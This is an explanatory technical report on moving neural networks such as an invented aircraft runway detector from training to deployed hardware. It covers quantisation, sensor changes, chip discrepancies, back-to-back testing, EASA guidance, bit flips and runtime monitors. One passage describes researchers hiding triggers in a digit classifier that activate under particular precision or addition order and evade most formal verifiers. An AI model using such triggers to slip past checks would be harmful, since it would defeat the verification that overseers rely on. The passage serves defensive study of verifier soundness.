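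The 2*e* condition describes the worst case. To estimate how likely a flip is, *The Vulnerability Window* treats quantisation as random noise added to the gap between two scores. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the probability of a flip is 50 per cent when the gap is zero, about 16 per cent when it equals *σ*, and about 2 per cent when it is twice *σ*. The flip rates of six models that score text were close to these predictions. But the method is useful only if the noise is small enough to leave most decisions unchanged. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, small gaps no longer predicted flips well on two of the vision models, where the conversion had flipped a large share of answers and accuracy had also changed.

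A standard test set can fail to reveal the accuracy lost through quantisation, because it may contain few of the inputs on which the original and quantised models disagree. When Guo and colleagues quantised an image classifier called ResNet-20 to 8 bits for Android phones, its accuracy on the standard test images was 83.06 per cent on two of the phones, against 83.05 for the original. On images altered with tools designed to expose differences between the two versions, the original scored 77.70 per cent and the quantised model 73.49. The altered images were deliberately difficult, so these scores do not show how much accuracy a user would lose.

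### A different camera is a different input

A new sensor changes the model's input rather than the calculation, which is where rounding and quantisation act. Two cameras pointed at the same scene produce different pixel values because their sensors respond differently to colour and low light, their lenses blur and distort the image differently, and their built-in software applies different sharpening and compression. A person may hardly notice these differences, but they can change every pixel by far more than a rounding error would.

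Vision models pick up these traces. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) describes a test with pairs of photographs of the same object or scene, one from a modern smartphone and one from another type of camera. Given one photograph, a model had to find its partner among other images. A model could be almost always right when the other images came from a different type of camera than the given photograph, but right less than 85 per cent of the time when they came from the same type. The model treated images of different things as more alike when they came from the same type of camera.

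The loss in performance depends on how different the sensors are. In *RAW-Adapter* (2025), a standard model that labels each part of a scene scored 57.55 when trained and tested on unprocessed images from an iPhone XS Max. The same model scored 54.21 on images from an iPhone X, which has a very similar sensor, and 48.80 on images from a Samsung S9. A manufacturer that replaces a discontinued camera with an "equivalent" therefore needs to compare the sensors as well as the resolution and frame rate.

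How large a loss seems also depends on what the result is compared with. *UniISP* (2026) presents a system for processing raw camera data and tests it on detecting people, bicycles and cars in dim outdoor scenes. On Nikon images, the system reached a mean average precision of 38.4 out of 100 after training on Nikon images and 32.1 after training on Sony images, so the change of camera lowered its score by about 6 points. *UniISP* describes the lower score as reasonable because it is only 2.1 points below that of a simpler baseline.

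In medicine, a new camera can change a model's accuracy on some diagnoses but not others. *From Canon to Nikon* (2026) covers 12 tasks on photographs of the retina. The researchers trained simple classifiers on Canon images, using features from an existing retinal model, then tested them on 2,191 other Canon images and 5,639 Nikon images. For most of the disease labels, including diabetic retinopathy, results on the two cameras were statistically hard to tell apart. For haemorrhage and for retinopathy caused by high blood pressure, the AUC fell by 0.15 to 0.28 on Nikon images. An average over all the tasks would have understated the drop for those two conditions.

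The researchers suspect that those labels depend more on the camera's colour and optics, which is plausible because a haemorrhage appears as a red patch on a reddish background. But they did not photograph the same eyes with both cameras, so differences between the two groups of patients could explain part of the fall.

A camera can also cause an error even when the model's output is correct. Suppose a mechanic replaces the camera on the invented aircraft and mounts the new one half a degree too far to one side. The model correctly locates the runway in the image, but the flight system still uses the old mounting angle. It therefore calculates a sideways position that is wrong by about 9 metres at one kilometre from the runway and about 26 metres at three. The angular error is the same in every image, so averaging successive images would not remove it.

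### What happened when researchers changed the processor

Studies that compare a model's outputs on different processors measure the changes in different ways. Some report the percentage of output numbers that changed by more than a small tolerance, which on its own is almost no evidence about safety. Others count changed answers, and a few check whether the new answers were worse.

Early work by Guo and colleagues shows how a software fault can look like a rounding problem. When they moved ResNet-20 from a server to three web browsers, its accuracy fell from 82.66 to 77.08 per cent in all three. For one image they traced through the network, the first-layer values on the server and in Chrome differed only around the seventh decimal place. By the last layer, the score for the server's answer was 8.46 on the server but 2.48 in Chrome, where the model output a different answer.

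A bug in the browser software caused the differences, although they seemed to grow steadily from layer to layer, as accumulated rounding errors might. The developers confirmed that the software mishandled one type of operation and said they would fix it. Guo and colleagues also used a conversion tool to move ResNet-20 from one software framework to another, and its accuracy fell to 74.35 per cent. The software in these tests is long out of date, but newer platforms have similar faults.

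Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such faults by splicing random pieces of about 4,000 real models into 100,000 artificial ones. They ran each artificial model with the same random inputs on five chips, and 87,840 ran successfully on all of them. They used an Nvidia chip as the baseline and recorded a discrepancy if any output number differed from the baseline by more than 0.0005 plus 0.01 per cent of the number's size.

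By that measure, 0.2 per cent of the models gave discrepant outputs on a chip from AMD, 0.4 per cent on one from Intel, 5.1 per cent on Huawei's Ascend and 14.1 per cent on a Mac. Rounding explained only some of the discrepancies. The researchers also found 13 faulty operations on the Ascend and 11 on the Mac. One of the Mac's faults was in a common operation that adds extra values around the edge of the data. Above a certain size, it overwrote existing data with corrupted values.

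The chips also handled impossible calculations differently. Dividing a positive whole number by zero gave 4,294,967,295 on the Nvidia chip, 0 on the Mac and the original number plus one on the AMD chip. Some operations on the Mac silently turned "not a number" into zero, which would make a failed calculation look like an ordinary result.

The study is better evidence that the faults exist than of how often they would affect a real product. The models were artificial, the inputs were random and there were no right answers to compare with. Random splicing probably also reached unusual operations that a working runway detector would never use. The Mac's figure of 14.1 per cent is not the share of answers that changed, because an output could exceed the tolerance without changing which score was highest.

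Michelson and colleagues directly measured changes in answers between machines by running two 4-bit language models on a Mac and on a Qualcomm RB3, a small board that a drone could carry. For each model, both machines used the same model file and prompts. Each model answered 1,999 of 2,000 seven-option questions about drone missions. The remaining question was too long and was counted as wrong on both machines.

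| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | LFM2 2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the Mac | 41.10% | 69.30% |
| Score on the board | 41.05% | 68.30% |
| Answers that changed | 56 | 224 |
| Right only on the Mac | 13 | 79 |
| Right only on the board | 12 | 59 |
| Wrong on both, with different answers | 31 | 86 |

About one in nine of LFM2's answers changed, but its score fell by only one point, a drop that could be due to chance. LFM2 was also the more accurate of the two models, so its higher accuracy had not made its answers more stable. In the runway model, corrected answers could similarly offset new errors in the overall score and hide a rise in failures under one condition, such as landings in low sun.

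The researchers reran 20 of the changed questions for each model three times on each machine. Each machine gave consistent answers and every disagreement recurred, so the changes were not random. But the two machines used different software as well as different chips, and the researchers did not trace the disagreements to a particular operation, so a software fault remains possible.

They also compared the probabilities a third model gave on a set of 100 questions. The model got 80 right on each machine and gave the same answer on both machines for 97. Yet on 32 of the questions, the probability of at least one option differed by more than 0.01, and the largest difference was 0.17. A system that acts only when the probability passes a threshold could therefore act on one machine but not on the other, even if the model gave the same answer on both.

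Pazienza did more to separate the possible causes. His study used AlphaFold 3, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. A *seed* is a number that fixes the model's random choices. For each input and seed, the model produces five candidate structures and ranks them by score. Pazienza ran 60 combinations of a protein and a smaller molecule with five seeds each, making 300 predictions on each machine. He kept the inputs, weights, seeds and settings the same across machines.

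Between two generations of Google's TPUs, the top-ranked candidate changed in 54 of the 300 predictions, or 18.0 per cent. As a control, Pazienza recompiled and reran the model on each machine. On both TPUs, all 1,500 candidates were identical after recompiling, so the changes between the TPUs came from the different chip and the instructions the compiler generated for it. On Nvidia's L4 GPU, recompiling alone changed the top candidate in 7.3 per cent of predictions. The newer TPU and the L4 disagreed on 20.7 per cent, 13.3 points more than the L4 did with itself after recompiling. Without the control, he might have attributed all of that disagreement to the change of machine.

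Near-ties again explain much of the pattern. The gap between the top two candidates was typically 0.0012, and changing the TPU typically moved a score by about 0.0003. The top candidate changed in 38.3 per cent of cases among the 20 per cent of predictions with the smallest gaps, compared with 6.7 per cent among the 20 per cent with the largest. Some changes at large gaps are expected, because a few scores move much more than is typical.

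Most of these flips did little harm. No candidate had exactly the same coordinates on both TPUs, and the top candidate changed in 18.0 per cent of predictions, but only 3.7 per cent of predictions went from correct to incorrect or the reverse. The figure was 3.3 per cent between the newer TPU and the L4, and about 10 per cent when only the seed changed. When the top candidate changed, the smaller molecule's two predicted positions were usually about 0.18 ångströms apart, and the study allowed an error of 2 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) A flip in the runway model could do more harm, because a taxiway and a runway may receive almost equal scores but are not interchangeable places to land.

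Higher precision removed most of the disagreement between chips. When Pazienza ran the main part of the network in 32-bit numbers and set multiplication to its highest precision, any two of the five TPUs and GPUs disagreed on between 0.3 and 2.0 per cent of predictions. With either change alone, the newer TPU and the L4 still disagreed on about 20 per cent. A setting that forces the L4 to repeat its calculations exactly stopped predictions from changing when the model was recompiled, but did not bring the L4's predictions any closer to the TPU's.

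The extra precision did not make AlphaFold 3 more accurate. Its success rate was 70.7 per cent on all five chips, compared with 70.0 to 71.0 per cent before. Each prediction also took about one and a half times as long, which may be acceptable in research but too slow for an aircraft. The runway model receives six images a second, so it has 167 milliseconds to process each one. If it normally takes 120 milliseconds, the same slowdown would raise that to 180, and the model could not keep up with the camera.

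## Checking the model on the hardware it will run on

A new processor can change the runway model's answers or make the model too slow for the camera, so engineers have to test the deployed model too and compare it with the trained one. It is best to compare versions after every step of the conversion, because comparing only the first and last shows that something changed but not which step caused it.

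### From the trained model to the deployed one

The conversion usually takes four steps.

1. *Export.* Engineers delete the parts that only training needs, turn the adjustable weights into constants and often translate the model into another file format. The calculation should stay the same, so they run the original and the exported model on one computer and expect differences no larger than rounding. The conversion that cut the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' image classifier to 74.35 per cent would have failed this check.
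2. *Optimisation.* Engineers quantise the model or replace some calculations with faster ones. These changes can alter answers, so the check has to cover individual answers as well as overall performance. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, would allow only optimisations that leave the model's behaviour and performance unchanged within stated tolerances. If an optimisation does alter them, the developers have to deal with it in the verification of the trained model.
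3. *Compilation.* The compiler produces instructions for the target hardware. Engineers test the compiled file and then install that same file on every aircraft. Compiling it afresh for each one would be risky, since recompiling alone can change answers, as Pazienza found on one GPU.
4. *Loading.* The aircraft's computer copies the file into memory and calculates a *checksum*, a short number that depends on every byte of the file. A mismatch shows that the copy is damaged.

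Even a perfect copy of the model can receive the wrong input. If the training images stored each pixel's values in the order red, green, blue, but the camera software delivers them as blue, green, red, then red and blue are swapped in the model's input. Engineers can catch this by feeding in stored images at the point where the camera connects, because images fed directly into the model would bypass the camera software.

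### Back-to-back testing

*Back-to-back testing* feeds identical inputs to two versions of a model and compares their answers one by one. The inputs must be recorded, because two live cameras would never produce exactly the same pixels. Engineers must also decide how closely the answers have to agree.

The strictest rule is bit-exact equality. It suits two aircraft with the same processor and compiled file, if the software always adds numbers in the same order. It is usually too strict for two different chips, which may round differently without either being faulty. Whole-number arithmetic is an exception, because the order of additions doesn't matter unless a total grows too large to store.

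A numerical tolerance allows small differences, and engineers can derive it from the safety requirement. For any image,

deployed model's error ≤ trained model's error + difference between the two outputs

With the earlier limit of 12 pixels, a tolerance of 0.5 pixels means the trained model must stay within 11.5 pixels. A looser tolerance makes the comparison easier to pass but leaves the trained model less room for error. The guarantee covers only the images the engineers compared, so those images should include many in which the runway and a taxiway score almost the same.

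The loosest rule is equal task performance, which requires only that both versions do equally well on a labelled test set. Engineers may need this rule for a heavily quantised model, because all its outputs shift a little. But average accuracy can stay the same even when the model's behaviour has changed in a dangerous way.

Suppose the trained and deployed versions of the runway model both process the same 200 recorded approaches, or 120,000 images, and each gets 120 images wrong, making both 99.9 per cent accurate. The trained model's errors are all isolated, so the flight system ignores them. The deployed model corrects 30 of those errors but makes 30 new ones, in ten runs of three consecutive images, each on a different approach into low sun. Ten of the 200 landings now count as failures, up from none. Accuracy is unchanged, but a back-to-back test would list the 60 images that flipped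 between right and wrong, and the approaches in which they occurred.

Back-to-back testing can also be done without knowing the correct answers, so engineers can use any recorded flight and label only the images on which the versions disagree. But the test misses errors that both versions make, so engineers still need to test the deployed model against correct answers and count its failures per landing.

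### Why a proof may not cover the deployed model

Some developers go beyond testing and use a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove a property of a neural network. A common property is that no small change to an image can change the answer. Let *x\** be an image that the network labels as a runway, and let *ε* be the largest permitted change to any pixel. The verifier tries to prove that

runway score − any other score ≥ 0, for every image within *ε* of *x\**

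A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as proved is true. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers. The deployed network rounds its results, and its hardware may add numbers in an order that the proof does not cover.

Many verifiers use *interval arithmetic*, which keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number and rounds both outwards so that the exact value stays between them. Such a verifier can still wrongly rule out the processor's actual result if the two add numbers in different orders. For example, consider the sum of 512 ones, plus 2⁵³, minus 2⁵³, in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. A verifier that works from left to right gets an interval containing only the exact answer, 512. But a processor that starts with 2⁵³, adds the ones individually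 and then subtracts 2⁵³ gets 0, because neighbouring numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart and each addition of 1 is rounded back to 2⁵³.

Szász and colleagues used sums like this to add hidden triggers to a network that reads handwritten digits. Each trigger was active only under certain conditions. The network's accuracy was 98.11 per cent with the trigger inactive and 0.11 per cent with it active. One pair of triggers responded to 32-bit or 64-bit precision. Three others responded to the order of addition, and the researchers tried these in eight environments that combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes (the number of images processed together). They then gave the altered networks to ten verifier set-ups.

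| Trigger | Where it became active | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | At the chosen precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | None of the 8 | 10 of 10 |

With one library on a GPU, the easiest trigger was active when the network processed images one at a time and inactive when it processed ten together. A developer who tested in batches of ten could have approved a network that failed on single images. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes against the harder trigger to luck, since those verifiers may have used wider intervals or a different order.

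The networks were sabotaged, so the experiments don't show how often a proof fails for an honestly built model. A proof with a wide margin probably survives ordinary rounding, because the 2*e* condition applies here too. The hard part is establishing *e* for every possible order of addition. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is computationally intractable in general.

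They describe conditions under which a verifier could solve the problem, but they did not build such a verifier. The deployed system would have to use one fixed order of operations, and the verifier would have to follow that order with the same precision and rounding. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which engineers can bound the rounding error. For the runway model, engineers would therefore have to settle the processor, compiled file and batch size before attempting a proof.

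### What aviation regulators ask for

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), from a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, treats it as a fundamental requirement that a model keep its performance guarantees when it moves to the operational hardware. The first half of its W-shaped development process ends with tests of the trained model, and the second half covers implementation and ends with tests of the deployed model. Developers who derive a guarantee from the trained model must understand how both the conversion and the change of platform affect that guarantee.

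EASA turned this into twelve objectives in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It calls the deployed model the "inference model". In outline, the developers of the runway model would have to:

- write down the requirements for the conversion, including the tolerances for comparing the two models, the memory and the longest permitted running time, and pass any new requirements to the safety assessment;
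- identify every conversion and optimisation, with the tools and hardware used for it, and check its effect on the model;
- list the properties that the model must keep and verify that no step has harmed them;
- assess the differences between the training platform and the one used for verification, unless they verify all the properties on the target hardware;
- measure the deployed model's performance on the test set, and its behaviour with sensor noise, in bad weather and on inputs from outside the operating domain;
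- test it on the target hardware, and again when connected to its real sensors and neighbouring systems;
- confirm that the tests cover every pair of operating conditions, such as night with rain.

The paper sets no numerical tolerance, so the developers have to choose and justify one. They also choose which properties to preserve. If they list only overall accuracy, the ten failed landings in the earlier example could go unnoticed, so they should also list agreement between individual answers. EASA expects developers to need specific methods for this objective, such as mathematical proofs. The work of Szász and colleagues gives developers a reason to check which arithmetic those proofs assume.

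Issue 02 states that existing hardware guidance does not account for some features of graphics processors (GPUs), including complex interference between tasks, and that GPUs will need their own guidance. An appendix that EASA added to the CoDANN II report in January 2024 analyses the obstacles to meeting the existing rules with a GPU.

Issue 02 is not binding, and its successor is unfinished. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and invited comments until 12 August. EASA still called it a proposal in a paper prepared for a conference in September 2026. The proposal extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the proposal's opening chapters, it keeps the W-shaped process, with implementation in the second half.

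The planned industry standard has also been delayed. EUROCAE, a European standards body, and its American counterpart SAE International are writing it together as ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE once gave the end of 2025 as its target, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, its working group's web page, lists the document as a draft due by 31 December 2026. The first ballot at SAE alone produced about 1,800 comments.

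The first edition may not cover the runway model. According to the presentation, the draft applies only to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes functions above assurance level C, on a scale where A is the strictest. If misleading guidance near the ground required level A or B, the makers would have to agree with the regulator on another route.

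### Whether the answer arrives in time

The *worst-case execution time* is the longest a program can take to run on given hardware. It is easier to work out for a typical image network than for most software, because the network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image of a given size, whatever the image shows.

The running time still varies, partly because a processor has to wait when the data it needs is in the main memory but not in its *cache*, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Other programs can push the model's data out of the cache or occupy the connection to the main memory. Processors may also slow down when they get hot. For some of the software around the network, the running time also depends on the image. For example, a routine that removes duplicate detections takes longer when the network marks 500 possible runways than when it marks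 five.

Engineers time the deployed model on the target hardware while the other programs run at their maximum load. Slower runs than those they measure may still be possible, so they can add a safety margin to the longest measured time, or calculate an upper limit from the program and a detailed description of the processor. The calculated limit is only as reliable as the description, which can be hard to obtain for a GPU.

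A small overrun on each image can build up into a long delay. If the runway model takes 180 milliseconds per image and images wait in a queue, it needs 108 seconds to process a 100-second approach, so the last output is eight seconds out of date. The system needs a timer that discards late outputs and software that skips old images so that the model always processes the newest one.

A language model's running time is harder to bound because the model runs the network once for each piece of text it produces, and the number of pieces depends on the answer. Engineers can limit the number of pieces. If the limit is 200 and each piece takes at most 20 milliseconds, generation takes at most four seconds. The system must then detect answers cut off by the limit, since the missing text might have included a warning.

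### Memory errors and faulty calculations

A model that passed every test can change later because the hardware develops a fault. For example, radiation, which is stronger at high altitude, can flip a bit in memory. The damage depends on which bit flips. In a weight of 0.5 stored in 32-bit floating point, flipping the last bit changes the value by about 0.00000006. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent, which sets the number's scale, changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

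Quantisation limits the damage a flipped bit can do. In the earlier 8-bit example, the computer stored a weight of 0.300 as 38 steps of 0.00787. The worst single flip turns 38 into −90, so the model uses a weight of −0.71. That is badly wrong, but a flip can produce an enormous weight only if it changes the stored step size.

Researchers study such errors by causing them on purpose, which is called *fault injection*. In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo and colleagues flipped individual bits in 19 image classifiers. Most of the models had at least one weight in which a single flipped bit destroyed more than 90 per cent of the accuracy. They estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of a model's weights could each cause a loss of more than 10 per cent, but this counts only the most harmful bit in each weight. If each vulnerable weight has only one such bit out of 32, about one random flip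 in 70 would do that much damage.

Processors can also miscalculate without reporting an error. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. Some gave wrong results only for certain operations or under certain conditions, so a brief factory test could miss them.

Several built-in tests can catch these faults, though each has blind spots:

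- Error-correcting memory stores extra bits alongside the data. Common versions repair one flipped bit in a group and detect two.
- Repeating the checksum during operation reveals weights that have changed since loading, but not a processor that miscalculates with the correct weights.
- A *known-answer test* runs the model on a stored image and compares the output with a stored result. The runway model takes 120 of its 167 milliseconds per image, so it has no time for this between camera images and would have to do it before the approach. A fault that appears later goes undetected.
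- A check within the calculation can catch errors as they happen.

The last kind relies on algebra. Suppose two units multiply the inputs 5 and 6 by the weights (2, 1) and (3, 4). Their outputs are 16 and 39, which add up to 55. The processor can also add the weights first, to get (5, 5), and multiply those by the inputs, which again gives 55. If a fault turns 39 into 47, the totals no longer match. In floating point, the check has to allow for rounding, so it can miss small errors. It also misses a weight that was already corrupt when the processor added the weights.

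### A production case: three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic, an American AI company, runs its Claude language models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. The company's account, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the software that runs the models.

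The first fault sent some requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers that the company had set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8 per cent of that model's requests. A routine change on 29 August to how work was shared among servers made the fault much worse, and in the worst hour 16 per cent of requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users repeatedly had poor results while others noticed nothing.

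The second fault came from a wrong setting on TPU servers in late August. It occasionally made the model assign a high probability to words or characters that rarely belonged in the answer. Some users who asked questions in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some got code with obvious mistakes.

The third fault began with a difference in precision. A language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability, and the software then chooses among the most likely ones. Claude calculated these probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the TPU compiler used 32 bits for some operations. Two parts of the program could therefore produce different results for which piece was the most likely, and the software sometimes dropped the best one. Anthropic had noticed the symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround.

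In August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to remove the difference in precision and took out the workaround because it seemed unnecessary. The workaround had been masking a compiler bug. The software used a faster, approximate method to find the most likely pieces, and the bug made that method return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug was hard to reproduce because it could come and go depending on which operations ran before or after it, or on whether debugging tools were on.

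Anthropic's usual tests did not reveal the decline. The company said this was because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and the test scores were too noisy. The complaints also looked inconsistent because the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. A back-to-back test of the new and old code might have found the third fault sooner, but only if it had used the affected batch sizes.

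The engineers corrected the routing and undid the faulty changes. They replaced the approximate method with an exact one and ran more operations in 32-bit precision, accepting a small loss of speed. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve its users.

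## Detecting wrong outputs while the system runs

Tests on the target hardware show how often the runway model is wrong, but not whether a particular output is wrong. A monitor has to check each output during the flight. A *missed error* is a wrong output that the monitor accepts, and a *false alarm* is a correct output that it rejects. When it rejects an output, a fallback takes over from the model. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu of NASA's Ames Research Center and Boeing, proposes a monitor for aerospace systems because methods for verifying neural networks before use often give only fairly weak guarantees.

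A monitor has to detect wrong outputs from indirect signs in the environment or in the model's inputs, internal values or outputs. It cannot compare an output with the right answer, because an aircraft that already had the right answer would not need the model.

### Environment, inputs and internal values

The environment is the easiest of these to check because engineers can write down the rules. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes a monitor that checks whether six numbers describing the aircraft's position and attitude are within fixed ranges. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and must not roll by more than 10 degrees. Satellite navigation and motion sensors could supply the position and attitude. The limits come directly from the operating domain, so engineers don't have to estimate them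 from data. The researchers ran the same check on their training images and found that only 7,868 of 12,212 were inside the operating domain.

Such a monitor can check only the conditions that its sensors measure. The operating domain in the study also required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the images came with no record of the weather, so the monitor did not check it. Such a monitor also accepts every wrong output that the model produces inside the domain.

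To monitor the inputs, the same researchers measured the brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges in each image. They fitted a curve to the spread of each property across the training images and marked off the most extreme values, such as the outer 1 per cent. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four properties is extreme. If each check rejects 1 per cent of ordinary images, the four together reject between 1 and 4 per cent, or 6 to 24 of the 600 images in an approach. The four properties do not capture what the image shows, so the monitor might not reject the river with two bridges that confused Daedalean's system, which could have had ordinary brightness and edges.

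The researchers checked the model's internals with a *box-abstraction monitor*. Before deployment, they ran the model on the training images and recorded the values in the last layer before the output, but only for correct detections. They sorted these sets of values into groups. For each group, they stored the lowest and highest level that each value reached, and these limits form a "box". In a toy network with two internal values and a single box, the first value might range from 2 to 5 and the second from 0 to 1. The monitor would then accept an output with the values 3 and 0.5, but reject one with the values 3 and 4 because 4 is outside the second range.

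The training examples set the limits of each box, so one unusual example can make a box much larger. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested leaving out the training images that a model gets wrong. Across 54 test scenarios, this raised the average share of errors that the monitor caught from 75 to 77 per cent, while the share of its rejections that were real errors stayed at about 68 per cent. The monitor still misses an error if the internal values fall inside a box, as they might when a taxiway looks much like a runway.

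### Checking outputs against physics and another sensor

A sudden jump in the calculated position can reveal a wrong output. If the invented aircraft never drifts sideways faster than 6 metres a second, it moves at most 1 metre sideways between images. When the calculated position moves 40 metres sideways from one image to the next, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. Engineers would set the threshold at 1 metre plus an allowance for the model's ordinary errors. The check misses errors that grow slowly or are present from the start. For example, if the model mistakes the parallel taxiway for the runway in the first image and every later one, the calculated position will change smoothly and pass the check.

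A second sensor can catch that. Suppose the sideways position from the camera has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 4 metres and the position from satellite navigation has one of 3 metres. If the two errors are independent, the typical difference between the positions is

√(4² + 3²) = 5 metres

The engineers might set the threshold at four times this, which is 20 metres. If the differences follow a bell curve, about one comparison in 16,000 will be a false alarm. An approach has 600 comparisons, so up to one approach in 26 would contain a false alarm. Mistaking a taxiway 150 metres away for the runway would produce a difference far over the threshold. But with an extra error of 15 metres, enough to put the aircraft over the edge of a 30-metre runway, the difference would exceed the threshold in only about 16 per cent of comparisons.

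This check is possible because satellite navigation measures the same quantity as the model. A model that marks tumours on a scan usually has no comparable measurement to check it against, and for many vision tasks the only practical alternative to a neural network is another neural network.

### Setting a confidence threshold with a guarantee

The simplest check on outputs rejects those with a low confidence score. Developers often choose the threshold that best balances wrong detections against missed objects. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches*, this gave a threshold of 0.695 for the runway detector. Choosing the threshold this way does not guarantee any limit on how many wrong outputs the check misses.

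*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that do provide such a promise, by comparing each new case with a set of past ones. In one version, the developers of the runway model collect 99 wrong outputs, each from a different landing, and sort them by confidence score. They set the threshold at the highest of the 99 scores and reject every output that does not exceed it. The next wrong output gets through only if its score is the highest of all 100. If the 100 errors are interchangeable, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the probability of a missed error is at most 1 in 100. More generally, with *n* past errors and the threshold at the *k*-th highest score,

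probability of missing the next error ≤ k / (n + 1)

Setting the threshold at the highest error score can cause many false alarms. If the highest score among the 99 errors were 0.98, and 40 per cent of correct outputs scored no higher, the monitor would reject that 40 per cent. Using the fifth-highest score instead, perhaps 0.90, might reduce false alarms to 8 per cent, but the guarantee would then allow 5 per cent of errors through.

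The guarantee depends on the errors being interchangeable. If snow on the ground makes the model confidently wrong in a way that none of the 99 examples captured, the calculation no longer applies. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) includes this problem in its formula for a calibrated alarm:

probability of a missed error ≤ δ + 1 / (n + 1) + shift

Here *δ* is the target rate and *n* is the number of calibration cases. The last term is the *total variation distance* between the calibration conditions and those in service, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. With a target of 1 per cent and 99 cases, the limit is 2 per cent if there is no shift and 7 per cent if the distance is 0.05. This distance is very hard to measure for camera images, and a large distance makes the limit useless.

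Even without a shift, the guarantee applies only to the average over all errors. If one error in 100 occurs in low sun, a monitor could miss every low-sun error and still meet a 1 per cent limit on missed errors. Developers who need the guarantee to hold in low sun have to collect enough low-sun errors to calibrate the monitor separately for that condition.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

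Much research on monitors has tried to detect *out-of-distribution* inputs, meaning those unlike the training data. The reasoning is that models do worse on such inputs. Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge monitors by whether they catch the model's errors, because a model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one wrongly.

Their first objection is that nobody can say exactly where unfamiliarity begins. When they brightened a set of test photographs in steps, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, then 55.2, then 37.9. After the first step, the images were certainly different from the training data, but a monitor that rejected them all as unfamiliar would produce mostly false alarms, because the classifier was still right on four in five.

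They then tested how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would help. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images and ran two networks on all 27 combinations. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that always told them apart from familiar ones. When the unfamiliar images showed objects outside the model's list of possible answers, the detector caught a median of less than 93 per cent of errors. It did worse on blurred or brightened images and on images altered to fool the model. All the errors it missed were on familiar images.

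In service, the share of errors caught could be far lower, because unfamiliar images would probably be rarer than in these tests. For example, a model might be wrong on 6.3 per cent of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. A perfect unfamiliarity detector would miss about 6 per cent of that model's errors if half of all images were unfamiliar, but about 86 per cent if only one in 100 were, because most of the errors would then come from familiar images.

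When Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, the ranking also depended on the test. A box-based monitor was clearly the best at catching errors, but not at catching unfamiliar inputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a later study of how to set monitor thresholds, uses their definition of a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar.

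Unfamiliar inputs are still worth detecting. A safety case rests on tests within the operating domain, so it gives no grounds for trusting an output outside that domain, even a correct one. In aviation, EASA's 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* calls for a monitor that checks whether inputs are within the boundaries for which the developers guarantee performance. It separately calls for monitoring the outputs and their confidence.

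Error detection also has a practical weakness in that developers can measure it only on errors they have collected, and the dangerous ones may be those nobody thought to look for. Guérin and colleagues themselves recommend including unfamiliar inputs in the tests. Their argument about how to score a monitor is convincing, but a monitor could still use unfamiliarity as one of its warning signs. Three of the four researchers later worked on *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches*, which combines error detection with detection of unfamiliar inputs.

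### Three monitors on a runway detector

In that study, the researchers trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an output as wrong if the detector missed the runway, marked something else or placed its box too inaccurately. By this strict standard, it was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the test images. They then added the three monitors described above, which check the environment, the inputs and the model's internals. The figures below are percentages of all test images.

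| Monitors in use | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Environment | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Inputs | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internals | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| Environment and internals | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

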